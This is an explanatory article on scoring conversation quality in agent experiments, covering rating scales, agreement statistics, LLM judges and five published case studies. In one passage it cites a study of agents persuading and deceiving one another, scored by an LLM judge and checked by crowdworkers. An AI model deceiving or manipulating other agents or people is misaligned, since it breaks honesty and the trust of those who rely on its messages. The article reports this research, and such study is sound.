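# Scoring dialogue quality in agent experiments with human raters and LLM judges

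## What it means to score a conversation

Researchers who build conversational software tell good conversations from bad ones by having someone read and score them, because no instrument measures whether a conversation is coherent or sounds natural. A person who does this is called a rater. When a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, does the scoring, it is called an LLM judge. Many of the conversations now come from agents, which are programs that use an LLM to pursue a goal, taking actions and exchanging messages with people or with each other.

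In an invented exchange, a scheduling agent asks a booking agent for a room for six people on Thursday. The booking agent replies that the only room free on Thursday seats four, but a room for eight is free on Friday. The scheduling agent thanks it warmly, takes the Thursday room, and adds that all six people will be very comfortable there. How coherent is this conversation?

On a Likert-style scale, the rater picks one of several ordered options, usually 5 or 7. If 1 means "not at all coherent" and 5 means "completely coherent", a rater might give this exchange a 2, because the ending ignores what came before it. In a pairwise comparison, the rater also reads another conversation, such as one in which the scheduling agent takes the Friday room, and chooses the better of the two. The choice doesn't show how far apart the conversations are, or whether either is good. In magnitude estimation,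 the rater gives any number in proportion to quality, often relative to a reference item with a fixed value. If the Friday version is set at 100, a rater who finds the Thursday version less than half as coherent might write 40. Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh (2020), in *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, used this format for chatbot replies and showed some of their raters a standard reply with a value of 100. Experiments can test which format gives the steadiest scores.

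Naming the quality to be scored takes as much care as choosing the scale. Finch, Finch and Choi (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation*, had raters score eight qualities, each with a one-line definition. One quality is whether responses are on-topic with the immediate dialogue history, and another is whether they avoid contradicting other information in the dialogue. The scheduling agent's last message is entirely on-topic but directly contradicts the booking agent. A rater told only to score "coherence" could reasonably use either definition, and so could give the exchange a 5 or a 1.

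### What gets a score, and who gives it

A score can apply to a single turn, a whole dialogue or the system that produced many dialogues. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) scores every assistant reply on dimensions such as emotionality and appropriateness. Finch and colleagues asked for one score per quality for each 30-turn conversation. System scores are usually averages of turn or dialogue scores.

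Scores at different levels can lead to different conclusions. Scored turn by turn, the room exchange might get 5, 5 and 1, an average of 3.7, even though it failed completely as a piece of scheduling. Raters can also disagree about individual chatbots but agree on how they compare. In an example from Finch and colleagues, group A gives two chatbots 3.0 and 3.5, and group B gives them 4.0 and 4.5. Both groups rate the second chatbot half a point higher, which is enough for an experimenter who only wants to compare systems.

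Finch and colleagues recruited most of the usual kinds of rater: 46 students who had chatted with the bots themselves, 8 students who only read the conversations, 32 crowdworkers from an annotation company and 3 chatbot developers. Participants know what they wanted from a conversation and how it felt, while outside raters have only the transcript or recording. This makes enjoyment harder for outside raters to judge, but it may make contradictions easier for them to spot. Participants' views can also serve as the standard for other scorers. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2026) tested LLM judges against CANDOR, a collection of 1,656 recorded conversations between strangers who filled in a survey afterwards.

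When both speakers are agents, no human participant can rate the conversation, so the scores have to come from outside raters, LLM judges or both. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of persuasion and deception among agents, used an LLM to score the transcripts, then recruited 247 people through the crowdwork site Prolific to check 300 of them.

### Why researchers stopped counting shared words

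All this reading is slow, and for a while dialogue researchers hoped to avoid it by borrowing formulas from machine translation and summarisation. These formulas compare a system's reply with one a person gave. BLEU counts how many of the reply's words and short word sequences also occur in the human reply, and penalises replies that are too short. ROUGE finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both replies in the same order, allowing gaps. METEOR also matches synonyms and paraphrases.

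Conversations are hard to score because they usually have many good continuations. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which someone suggests seeing a film. The recorded human reply declines and asks for something active. A model's reply accepts with enthusiasm and mentions a new film about Turing. This reply is sensible, but its BLEU score against the human reply is 0.

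Liu and colleagues then checked the formulas against human ratings. For replies to Twitter conversations, the best word-overlap formula was a version of BLEU that counts single words and word pairs. Its rank correlation with the ratings was 0.36, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. For technical support conversations about the Ubuntu operating system, its correlation was 0.04. Ratings from two halves of the human rater pool correlated at about 0.95 on both sets of conversations. Length also affected the formulas' scores. When a Twitter reply differed from the human one by six words or more, the average single-word BLEU score fell from 0.17 to 0.10, while the average human rating barely changed (2.66 against 2.57).

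Santhanam and colleagues cite this kind of result as the reason chatbot researchers turned to crowdworkers. The move made human ratings the standard to match, so it matters a good deal how trustworthy those ratings are.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how far repeated or independent ratings of the same conversation agree. Validity is whether a score measures the quality it is said to measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) links random error to unreliable scores and systematic error to invalid ones. A rater who gives the room exchange a 2 on Monday and a 4 on Tuesday is unreliable. If ten raters all give it a 5 because the agents were so polite, their scores are very reliable but measure politeness instead of the intended quality.

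Specialists in measurement often use "reliability" more narrowly. In *Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies*, Pittelkow, Mönch and colleagues (2026) use it only for how well scores distinguish the things being rated, and compute it as the variation between those things divided by the total variation in the scores. "Agreement" is the degree to which scores are identical. If every conversation in an experiment is about equally good, raters can score within a fraction of a point of each other and still have poor reliability in the narrow sense, because the conversations differ so little.

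Raters can agree with each other and still be wrong. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked crowdworkers to mark whether LLM outputs contained various kinds of error. On factual errors, the crowdworkers' agreement was 0.64 on a statistic that corrects for chance, which Hosking and colleagues count as good. In a further experiment, the researchers used hidden instructions to make models write either cautiously or very confidently, and checked 300 examples for each error type themselves. Judged against the researchers' own reading, which they admit is not strictly unbiased, the crowdworkers missed factual errors, and missed more of them when the text sounded confident. This is what one would expect of busy people who check tone because checking facts takes longer.

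A smaller check in *Averaging Bias* (2026) points the same way. Five LLM judges checked summary sentences that people had labelled faithful to their source. All five found an unsupported claim in 13.9% of the sentences in one dataset and 9.8% in another. A closer look at ten flagged sentences from each dataset confirmed a real error in four from the first and five from the second. So the people had missed some errors, and the unanimous judges were wrong about half the time.

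LLM judges can be consistent without being valid. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested seven judges with small edits, some harmless, which should not change a verdict, and some that altered the quality being judged, which should. The judges scored 0.945 for keeping their verdicts after harmless edits and 0.319 for changing them after the other kind. Agreement among several judges is also weak evidence of validity. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) found judges that agreed with one another about as well as people do but agreed with people much less.

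### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the percentage of conversations to which two raters give the same score. Its weakness is that some matches happen by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Moons and Vandervieren (2025), in *Measuring agreement among several raters*, give the formula as

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where Pₒ is the agreement observed and Pₑ the agreement expected by chance. Kappa usually runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for chance-level agreement, and it works for exactly two raters.

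Correcting for chance can lower agreement scores sharply. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, two people read each of 53 transcripts. On one set of yes-or-no questions, they gave the same answer 68% of the time, but kappa was only 0.27, which implies chance agreement of about 56%. On another set, where people confirmed or rejected the LLM's findings, raw agreement rose to 76% but kappa fell to 0.14, which implies chance agreement of about 72%. Chance agreement is high when raters answer yes to nearly everything, because two raters would then match most of the time even if they paid no attention.

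Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, and it runs from −1 to 1. It works with any number of raters and with missing scores, and it can count a gap of three points as worse than a gap of one. *K-Alpha Calculator* (Marzi, Balzano and Marchiori, 2024) gives the customary thresholds: 0.80 or more is satisfactory, 0.67 to 0.79 supports tentative conclusions, and anything lower is poor.

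The intraclass correlation is the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between the rated things, and it usually falls between 0 and 1. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) distinguishes a consistency version, which ignores one rater's tendency to score higher than another, from an absolute-agreement version, which counts it as error. Spearman's rank correlation compares two sets of scores only by their order, and runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for the same order.

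Suppose Ana and Ben each rate four conversations on a 5-point scale. Ana gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4, and Ben gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5.

| Statistic | Value for Ana and Ben |
|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa, treating the options as unordered | −0.23 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, using squared differences | 0.71 |
| Intraclass correlation, absolute agreement | 0.77 |
| Intraclass correlation, consistency | 1 |
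| Spearman's rank correlation | 1 |

Ana and Ben never give the same score, but their rank correlation is perfect. None of these numbers is wrong. An experimenter who wants to know which conversation was best can use either rater's scores. But the share of conversations that scored 4 or more is a quarter by Ana's scores and half by Ben's.

The same thing happens with LLM judges. Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) point out in *Judge's Verdict* that a judge could correlate perfectly with people while always being too harsh or too lenient. Züfle and colleagues report both kinds of statistic for their judges, and one model that read transcripts had a rank correlation of 0.24 with the participants' scores but an alpha of 0.07. That model's scores were consistently low, which probably explains part of the gap. Because correlation misses this kind of bias, *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal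 reasoning in German law, also reports the average distance between judge and human grades, and a kappa for the pass-or-fail decision.

### How an LLM judge produces a score

An LLM judge is mostly a prompt, the text a researcher sends to the model. To score the room exchange, the researcher first decides whether to give the model one conversation at a time, a pair, or a longer list to rank. The researcher then states the task in the prompt, such as rating a conversation's coherence from 1 to 5.

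The rubric comes next. It defines the quality and describes what earns each score. It might reserve 1 for conversations in which the speakers ignore each other throughout, 3 for those with one clear break, and 5 for those where every turn fits. The room exchange gets a 3 under that rubric, though a rater without a rubric might give it a 2. The transcript follows, sometimes with a model answer for comparison or examples that people have already scored. The prompt in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* includes selected reference examples, each with five people's ratings and written reasons.

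The prompt ends with instructions for the output. Many researchers ask for reasoning before the number, hoping for a more careful verdict. Züfle and colleagues, who asked for a score from 0 to 10, tried versions in which the model first summarised the conversation or answered questions from the participants' survey. An ordinary program then extracts the score from the text the model generates, though this can fail. Züfle and colleagues gave up on one audio model because they could not reliably extract scores from its responses.

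Some set-ups run the judge model more than once. Han and colleagues used a judge that compares a system's answer with a correct one. They ran it with two prompts that present the answers in different orders, to reduce the effect of position. Each run gives a score of 0, 2 or 4. The program divides each score by 4 and averages the two, so scores of 4 and 2 become 0.75.

Small choices in the prompt change what the judge measures. Chehbouni and colleagues compared how several research teams had asked LLMs to score the fluency of the same news summaries. All the teams tested their judges against the same human scores, from raters who had seen five summaries side by side and used a scale from 1 to 5. One team gave its judge a scale from 1 to 3 and its own definition of fluency. Another used both 1 to 5 and 1 to 100. A third gave no definition and asked for either a score from 1 to 10 or a choice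 between two summaries.

### Three things called an anchor

The word "anchor" has at least three meanings across this literature, and a reader who confuses them can mistake a paper's claim for its opposite.

In psychology, anchoring bias is the tendency for a number or example that someone encounters early on, called an anchor, to pull their later judgements towards it. Santhanam and colleagues suspected that the reference value of 100 in magnitude estimation might act as an anchor, increasing agreement between raters by keeping all their scores near 100.

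In survey research, an anchor is a label at the end of a scale, such as "not at all coherent". Anchors are meant to give the numbers a common meaning, and survey researchers don't regard them as a bias in themselves.

In work on LLM judges, an "anchor set" is a calibration set of conversations that both human raters and a judge have scored. Researchers use it to map the judge's scores onto the human scale. Züfle and colleagues recommend a fixed set of 32 conversations. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) also uses the term for a small set with human labels, used to correct a judge without retraining it.

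Some uses mix these meanings. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) describes placing one scored example in the judge's prompt to "anchor" its scale, and calls this calibration. But the example's score comes from the model rather than a rater, and nothing maps the results onto human ratings. The method is closer to a deliberate use of anchoring in the psychological sense.

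## How published agent experiments collect their ratings

To judge a score in a paper about agents, a reader needs to know who the raters were, what they read or heard, what question they answered and how closely they agreed. Researchers differ widely in how they handle these points and in how many of them they report. The five studies described here are case reports, so they show what a reader can conclude from a particular set of choices, but not how common any practice is in the field.

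### Two early cases from 2023

*Generative Agents* (Park, O'Brien et al., 2023) placed 25 characters run by a language model in a small simulated town. Each character kept a written memory of what it observed, drew broader conclusions from that memory (a step called reflection) and planned its day. To test whether these abilities made the characters more believable, the researchers ran the town for two simulated days and then interviewed the characters. The questions tested memory (for example, "Who is running for mayor?"), self-knowledge, plans, reactions and reflection.

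The raters were 100 adults in the United States, recruited through Prolific and fluent in English. Each watched a replay of one character's life and could look through its memory. The rater then saw one question of each kind, with answers from five sources: the full system, three versions with some or all of the parts switched off, and a crowdworker who had watched the same replay and answered in character. The rater ranked the sources from most to least believable. The task took about 30 minutes.

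To estimate how far apart the sources were, Park and colleagues converted the rankings to scores with TrueSkill, a rating system for video game players, treating each ranking as the result of a match. The full system scored 29.89, the version without reflection 26.88, the version without reflection or planning 25.64, the crowdworkers 22.95 and the version with every component removed 21.21. A Kruskal-Wallis test, which checks whether groups differ in rank by more than chance, gave 150.29 (p < 0.001). In follow-up tests, every pair differed significantly except the bottom two.

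The Kruskal-Wallis test assumes that each group comes from different people, but here the same 100 people ranked all five sources. The Friedman test is the usual choice for that design. If each rater contributed one complete ranking, the published figure converts to a Friedman value of about 120, well above the 18.5 needed for significance at the same level, so the result is still significant. The same arithmetic gives a Kendall's W of about 0.3, on a scale from 0 for no shared order to 1 for identical rankings. This is a rough substitute for the agreement figure that the evaluation lacks. The raters tended towards the same order, but individual rankings varied a lot, partly because raters saw different characters and questions.

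Park and colleagues report a gap of about eight standard deviations between the full system and the weakest version. These standard deviations come from TrueSkill, where they measure uncertainty about a source's rating and tend to shrink as more rankings come in. They don't measure how much raters differ from one another, so the figure isn't comparable with an ordinary effect size.

These raters also judged interview answers, which are not quite conversations. Their believability rankings don't cover the characters' conversations with each other in the town, some of which the researchers found stiff. For example, a character called Mei often greeted her own husband formally when starting a conversation.

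In *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu et al., 2023), people scored whole conversations between two agents playing characters with private goals. In one scenario, the buyer wants an antique chair for $80 and the seller wants $90 for it. The agents take turns to speak, gesture or act, for up to 20 turns. Raters then score each character on seven dimensions, each with an 11-point scale. Goal completion, believability and new knowledge run from 0 to 10. The effects on the relationship and on finances run from −5 to 5, where negative scores mean harm. Keeping secrets and obeying social rules run from −10 to 0, because the researchers treat good behaviour there as the minimum expected.

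The raters came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdwork site, where 43 of 235 workers passed a paid qualification task. The researchers rejected workers whose scores correlated poorly with the researchers' scores, and two team members read the workers' written reasons. The instructions included good and bad examples for each dimension. Two people rated each of 222 conversations without knowing whether a person or a model was playing a character. They gave 14 scores per conversation, each with a written reason, in about 10 to 15 minutes. When agreement in a batch was low, the researchers reread the reasons and requested new ratings if a worker had ignored the guidelines.

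This careful selection means that the agreement figures describe raters chosen partly for thinking like the researchers. The two figures are also hard to reconcile. Pairwise agreement was 84.85%, but Randolph's kappa was only 0.503, which Zhou and colleagues calculated after merging the 11 points into 5 wider bands. Randolph's kappa sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of options, here 0.2, so a value of 0.503 implies that two raters picked the same band about 60% of the time. The 84.85% must use a looser definition of a match.

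Randolph's kappa also overstates rater reliability on any dimension where nearly every conversation gets the same score. The models rarely broke social rules, and their average scores ranged from −0.07 to −0.11 on a scale that goes down to −10. Two raters who entered 0 for every conversation without reading any of them would get a perfect kappa.

GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, scored the same conversations under the same instructions. When models played the characters, its scores correlated with the average human score at 0.71 for goal completion but only 0.45 for believability, the dimension closest to naturalness. When people played the characters, the correlations were 0.78 and 0.27. Zhou and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 could, with caution, replace human raters on some dimensions.

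*SOTOPIA-π* (2024) built on SOTOPIA by using GPT-4's scores to train agents, and collected human ratings as a check. *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025) describes SOTOPIA as the most authoritative benchmark in its field and keeps its seven dimensions. It gives the overall score, the average of the seven, a range of −25/7 to 45/7. The original ranges average to −30/7 to 40/7, so one dimension's range seems to have shifted up by five points. If the scores shifted with it, the overall scores in the 2025 paper aren't comparable with those in the original SOTOPIA paper.

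### Ten raters and sixty games of Werewolf

In the party game Werewolf, players with hidden roles argue about which of them is the werewolf and then vote someone out. Tanaka, Uchiyama and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What to Say*, built agents that decide when to speak as well as what to say. Their agent writes several private thoughts, scores how much each is worth saying, and speaks if the highest score passes a threshold. The baseline agent decides whether to speak based only on whose turn it seems to be. When anyone may speak, it does so 30% of the time.

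Ten raters from CrowdWorks, a crowdsourcing site, each watched six games in Japanese. The games played back in real time as an animated chat, so raters could see the pauses. Raters first had to answer seven questions about the rules correctly, and they could retake the quiz until they did. They knew that all the dialogue came from AI agents. Each rater saw three games from one system and then three from the other, and the researchers varied which system came first.

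After each game, the rater scored six statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Some of the statements cover more than one thing. "The dialogue felt natural and resembled a conversation between humans" combines two qualities, and a chat can read smoothly without resembling human conversation. "Each player was well engaged in the discussion" requires a single score for five players, who may have behaved quite differently.

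The new system had the higher average on all six statements. The gap was largest for engagement (5.0 against 4.3) and for the timing of speech and silence (3.9 against 3.3). Tanaka and colleagues averaged each rater's scores for each system and compared them with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The test takes the difference between each rater's two averages, ranks the ten differences by size, and adds up the ranks separately for the raters who scored each system higher. To reach p < 0.05, the smaller total can be at most 8 out of 55, so the raters have to favor the same system fairly consistently. No statement met that threshold, and the smallest p-value was 0.121. When asked which half of the session felt more natural and human-like, four raters chose the baseline, three chose the new system and three called it a tie.

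Because each rater scored both systems, a harsh rater lowers both averages and has little effect on the comparison. But only one person rated each game, so the researchers could not calculate agreement between raters, as they acknowledge. The written comments may be the most useful data, because they revealed a problem that averages on a 7-point scale would not have shown. Raters complained that the new agents often failed to answer direct questions. The researchers identified a likely cause, which is that the new system makes five calls to a language model before speaking, compared with two for the baseline, and can miss the right time to reply.

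### Rating speech when a machine outscores people

In *SpokenUS*, Lee, Pyo and colleagues (2026) built a model that plays the customer in spoken conversations with a booking assistant. They compared it with five other speech models and with recordings of real people pursuing the same goals.

Ten evaluators, recruited through the researchers' professional networks, rated the conversations. Each was a native English speaker or had lived for at least three years in Australia, Canada, the United States or the United Kingdom. They began with practice clips of high and low quality, then scored the customer's side of each conversation for naturalness, conversational flow and spoken behaviour, on 5-point scales with a written description for every point. The seven sources appeared in shuffled order, labelled with letters. Each evaluator rated all seven sources on 6 or 7 of the 20 goals, for a total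 of 42 or 49 conversations and more than 100 scores.

The reported reliability is an intraclass correlation of 0.726. This figure applies to the average of three people's scores. A standard formula, Spearman-Brown, converts the reliability of a three-rater average, r₃, into that of a single rater:

r₁ = r₃ / (3 − 2r₃)

With r₃ = 0.726, the reliability of a single rater is about 0.47, which is what an experimenter should expect if they copy this protocol but collect only one rating per conversation. Lee and colleagues also used the consistency version of the statistic, in a form that assumes the same raters scored everything, but different groups of evaluators scored different goals. The sources' average scores ranged widely, from 2.32 to 4.06, so the reliability could well be lower for two systems of similar quality.

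SpokenUS had the highest average score (4.06), followed by the real people (3.67) and the best of the other models (3.18). On naturalness, which rates how human-like the customer's voice sounds, the real people scored 3.58, between "Somewhat natural but clearly synthetic" (3) and "Natural sounding" (4). Lee and colleagues suggest two reasons. The recordings have telephone sound quality, and some accents may have been unfamiliar because nearly half of the conversations in the source collection come from South Africa. If either explanation is right, the scale partly measured something other than how human the speaker was. The researchers report no significance test for the difference in scores. They also give no breakdown by the evaluators' first language, which might have helped to separate the two explanations.

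The ratings also cover only successful conversations, because the researchers picked goals that every source had conveyed in full within ten attempts. This makes the comparison fairer, but it leaves out how each model sounds when a conversation goes wrong.

### Following quality from turn to turn

Lu, Jeuring and Gatt (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues*, asked whether a model's replies get worse as a conversation goes on. They used a negotiation exercise from a company that makes communication training software. For each of 23 turns, they took the reply a human author had scripted and generated an alternative with Llama 3, a language model from Meta, which they had trained further on similar exercises.

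The 38 raters were all "fluent in English". Half came from the researchers' social networks and half from Prolific. A pilot had suggested that rating 23 pairs in one sitting would tire people, so each rater saw 11 or 12. They first went through the conversation choosing the better reply of each pair, in random order. Then they saw the same pairs again and rated every reply on six scales. Two scales had two options, three had three, and the overall quality scale had five.

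The order of these tasks probably affected the answers, because raters scored each reply after they had already chosen or rejected it. The question about overall quality begins "Given your answers above", which encourages raters to make this last score consistent with the others. Lu and colleagues found that overall quality correlated most strongly with how interesting a reply was (0.66), and some of that correlation may come from the question's wording. The two-option scale for whether a reply was understandable did little to distinguish between replies, because nearly all of them passed.

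They analysed the ratings with linear mixed-effects models, which estimate a trend over turns while allowing each rater a different starting level. The gap in overall quality between the human-written replies and the model's widened by 0.029 points per turn (p = 0.001), which they describe as a sharp decline in the model's replies. Their coefficients suggest that the gap grew almost entirely because the human-written replies improved. This reading assumes that those replies were the baseline, as they describe for a later analysis. On that assumption, the human-written replies gained 0.027 points per turn and the model's lost 0.002, which adds up to a gain of about 0.6 points and a loss of about 0.04 from the first turn to the last.

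The pairwise choices showed no significant trend. Most raters preferred the human reply on 20 of the 23 turns, but the model's share ranged from 5% to 68%. It was lowest on turn 12, where the scripted supplier offers a free consultant for two weeks and the model's supplier refuses any discount. With a single scenario, it is hard to separate the effect of a turn coming late from the effect of its content.

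As a check, the researchers had an LLM judge, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, rate the same replies. Without examples in the prompt, its overall scores had a correlation of 0.52 with the human ones, but the correlation was zero for replies written by a model. With six scored examples from the same conversation in the prompt, the overall correlation rose to 0.66. The researchers then used this version on three new scenarios, where the gap also widened, but the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.067). The new scenarios had no human ratings, so this check depends on the judge working as well on them as on the negotiation.

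### The protocols side by side

| | Park and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues | Tanaka and colleagues | Lee and colleagues | Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 100 | 43, two per conversation | 10, one per game | 10, at least three per conversation | 38, each on half the turns |
| Source | Prolific, US | Mechanical Turk | CrowdWorks | Professional networks | Social networks and Prolific |
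| Language rule | Fluent in English | **Unreported** | **Unreported**; games in Japanese | Native, or three years' residence | Fluent in English |
| First-language breakdown | **Unreported** | **Unreported** | **Unreported** | **Unreported** | **Unreported** |
| Format | Ranking of five sources | Seven 11-point scales | Six 7-point statements | Three 5-point scales | Pairwise choice; six scales of 2, 3 or 5 points |
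| Time taken | About 30 minutes in all | 10–15 minutes per conversation | **Unreported** | **Unreported** | **Unreported** |
| Training or screening | **Unreported** | Qualification task, examples | Rules test | Practice clips | Instructions only |
| Blinding | **Unreported** | Human or model hidden | Raters knew all was AI; system labels **unreported** | Sources under letters, shuffled | Random order; labels **unreported** |
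| Agreement | **Unreported** | Kappa 0.503 | Impossible to calculate | ICC 0.726 for averages of three | **Unreported** |
| Main test | Kruskal-Wallis, Dunn | Correlation with GPT-4, t-tests | Wilcoxon signed-rank | **None reported** | Mixed-effects models |

### When time, language or agreement is missing

None of the five teams describes a time limit, and only two say how long the work took. SOTOPIA's raters gave fourteen scores with written reasons in 15 minutes, which is about a minute per score, including the time to read the conversation. When a paper gives no figure, a reader can't rule out that some raters skimmed. In the invented exchange about the meeting room, only the last line is incoherent, so a rater who stopped early could honestly give the exchange a 5. Missing times also make a null result harder to interpret. The Werewolf raters may have found little difference between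 the systems because there was little, or because they paid too little attention to notice it. Experiments covered later show how much rater speed and time limits can matter.

First language matters most for qualities such as naturalness, which raters judge by their own sense of the language. Some of the Werewolf raters noticed phrasing that sounded translated, which someone who learned Japanese as an adult might have missed. If a paper describes its raters only as "fluent in English", they could be lifelong speakers or people who use English only at work. Readers then can't tell whose idea of natural the scores represent, or whether another group would have ranked the systems differently. Second-language raters are not necessarily worse, but the evidence on that is a separate matter.

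A missing agreement figure matters less when the differences are large and there are many raters. Park and colleagues had 100 people rank every source, and the differences were large enough to show despite any disagreement among them. With small differences and few raters, the reader can't tell how to interpret the result. A gap of 0.3 points could mean that nearly everyone saw a slight improvement, or that half the raters saw a big one and the rest saw a decline. The first case would call for more raters, and the second for a clearer definition of the quality being rated.

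Agreement between people also provides a standard for LLM judges. The judge in the role-play study correlated with human ratings at 0.66. That is about as good as can be expected if two groups of raters would have correlated with each other at 0.7, but if they would have reached 0.95, the judge's scores fail to reflect much of what people notice. Lu and colleagues had several people rate each reply, so they could calculate the correlation between groups of raters from their existing data.

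## Experiments comparing rating scales and rater groups

Other researchers have tested how the choice of scale or raters affects results, which the five case reports cannot show. They had the same conversations, or the same chatbots, rated by several groups of people or in several formats. Most of the chatbots date from 2018 to 2022 and made cruder mistakes than current models do, so the findings about how people use scales should apply to current models better than the findings about how easily people tell chatbots apart.

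### Four formats for the same fifty conversations

Santhanam and Shaikh (2019), in *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output*, took 50 conversations from Reddit and had three models write a reply to each. Raters judged how readable each reply was and how coherent, which here meant how well it fitted the topic. The raters were Mechanical Turk workers with the site's "Master" qualification, 40 for each of four formats:

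- a Likert-style scale from 1 to 6
- magnitude estimation from 0 to 999, with a reply written by a person fixed at 100
- magnitude estimation in which a formula set the value of that reference reply, so that it varied between conversations
- a ranking of the replies from best to worst, known as best-worst scaling

The table gives the intraclass correlation in its consistency and absolute-agreement versions. Only absolute agreement counts differences in harshness between raters as error.

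| Format | Readability: consistency / agreement | Coherence: consistency / agreement | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likert-style, 1–6 | 0.75 / 0.59 | 0.83 / 0.77 | 33 min |
| Magnitude estimation, reference at 100 | 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.92 / 0.92 | 43 min |
| Magnitude estimation, computed reference | 0.83 / 0.83 | 0.81 / 0.81 | 43 min |
| Best-to-worst ranking | 0.75 / 0.75 | 0.80 / 0.80 | 33 min |

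In Santhanam and Shaikh's experiment, the Likert-style scale gave the lowest agreement for both readability and coherence. They conclude that it also gave the lowest consistency, but on that measure it tied with ranking for readability and beat two of the other three formats for coherence. Its weakness was that some raters gave higher scores overall than others. Ranking can't have this problem because every rater must assign the same set of ranks.

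The correlations look high for crowdworkers, and they probably describe the average of all 40 raters instead of a single one. When Santhanam and Shaikh split each group in two by completion time, both parts had lower figures than the whole group in every format, which is what happens when fewer people contribute to an average. The Spearman-Brown formula for *k* raters converts the figures:

r₁ = rₖ / (k − (k − 1) rₖ)

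With *k* = 40, the readability figure of 0.75 for Likert-style ratings corresponds to 0.07 for a single rater, and the 0.95 for magnitude estimation corresponds to 0.32. The fixed reference clearly improved consistency, but an experimenter who hires three people per conversation will get a figure well below 0.95.

Group size also complicates a finding about experience. Raters who had never evaluated dialogue systems were more consistent than those who had, but they were also the larger group in every format. For magnitude estimation with the fixed reference, the 33 newcomers reached a consistency of 0.95 on readability, while the 7 experienced raters reached only 0.37. By the same formula, 7 typical raters should have reached about 0.77, so group size alone doesn't explain the gap, though one or two unusual raters in such a small group might.

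Raters using the best-performing format, magnitude estimation with a fixed reference, may have agreed with each other partly because they had stopped distinguishing a reply's readability from its relevance to the topic. A readable reply can be off topic, yet the rank correlation between the two ratings was 0.79 in this format, compared with 0.1 under the Likert-style scale. Santhanam and Shaikh suspected anchoring bias towards the reference value, which Santhanam and colleagues tested in a separate experiment a year later. The 2019 study had no group that used a wide numerical scale without a reference, so it can't separate the effect of the scale from the effect of the reference.

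### Chatting first, then moving a slider

Ji, Graham and colleagues (2022), in *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, used a wide scale with no reference. Mechanical Turk workers sent a bot at least ten messages and then rated seven statements about the conversation, such as "The conversation with the chatbot was interesting", on a slider from 0 to 100. The slider was labelled only at its ends, with "strongly disagree" and "strongly agree".

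Ji and colleagues screened out careless workers by having each one rate a deliberately bad bot. A more common check is to include an item of known high quality, but a worker who gives everything a high score passes it. The bad bot answered with random lines from other conversations, with some of the words in each line replaced by words from elsewhere. Every worker had six conversations in shuffled order, five with ordinary bots and one with the bad bot, without knowing which was which. The researchers then compared each worker's ratings of the bad bot with that worker's other ratings, and discarded all of the worker's ratings if the bad bot's were not significantly lower (p < 0.05). In the first run 173 of 249 workers passed, and in the second 139 of 248.

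The researchers then standardised each worker's scores by subtracting that worker's average rating and dividing by their standard deviation. For example, a 70 from someone who averages 60 with a standard deviation of 10 becomes 1.0. This removes differences between workers in how harshly they rate and how much of the slider they use.

To measure reliability, Ji and colleagues ran the experiment twice on the same ten bots, with new conversations each time. The bots' overall scores in the two runs correlated at 0.969. The correlation was 0.959 without standardisation, which therefore helped only slightly, probably because each bot's score already averaged over many harsh and lenient workers. In a third run, workers had to discuss a set topic instead of choosing one, and the overall scores still correlated at 0.984 with those from the first run.

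This correlation is impressive, but it is between ten averages, each from roughly 75 to 115 conversations. The bots' raw overall scores in the first run ranged from 29 to 52 out of 100, and bots that far apart will usually keep their order. Comparing the bots in pairs is a stricter test. At p < 0.05, the two runs led to the same conclusion about which bot was better for 82% of pairs, so nearly one conclusion in five depended on the run.

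Passing the filter shows that a worker can tell conversation from incoherent text, but not that they can tell a good agent from a slightly better one. The method was cheap, at under $250 a run, partly because workers earned only $0.99 for six conversations of nearly seven minutes each, or about $1.50 an hour.

The statement "It was obvious that I was talking to a chatbot" had much lower repeat reliability than the rest, with a correlation of 0.646 between runs. Most workers agreed with it about every bot, so no bot averaged above 36 out of 100 for seeming human in those two runs. This may partly explain the low reliability, because scores crowded near either end of a scale leave less room for differences between systems.

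### When almost half the scores are fives

A ceiling effect occurs when so many conversations get the highest score that the scale can't separate the good ones from the very good ones. Liang, Zou and Yu (2020), in *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings*, found a severe ceiling effect in 3,608 conversations about films between Amazon Alexa customers and Gunrock, the chatbot that won the 2018 Alexa Prize. At the end of each conversation, the customer rated how likely they were to talk to the bot again, from 1 to 5. 5 was the most common rating, at 44.0%, followed by 4 at 18.4%, 3 at 15.7%, 2 at 11.2% and 1 at 10.7%.

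This distribution makes the scale less sensitive in two ways. If a new version of the bot deserved one more point in every conversation, the average would rise by only 0.56, because 44% of the conversations already have the top score of 5. Ties also become common. Two conversations drawn at random have the same score 28% of the time, and that score is usually 5.

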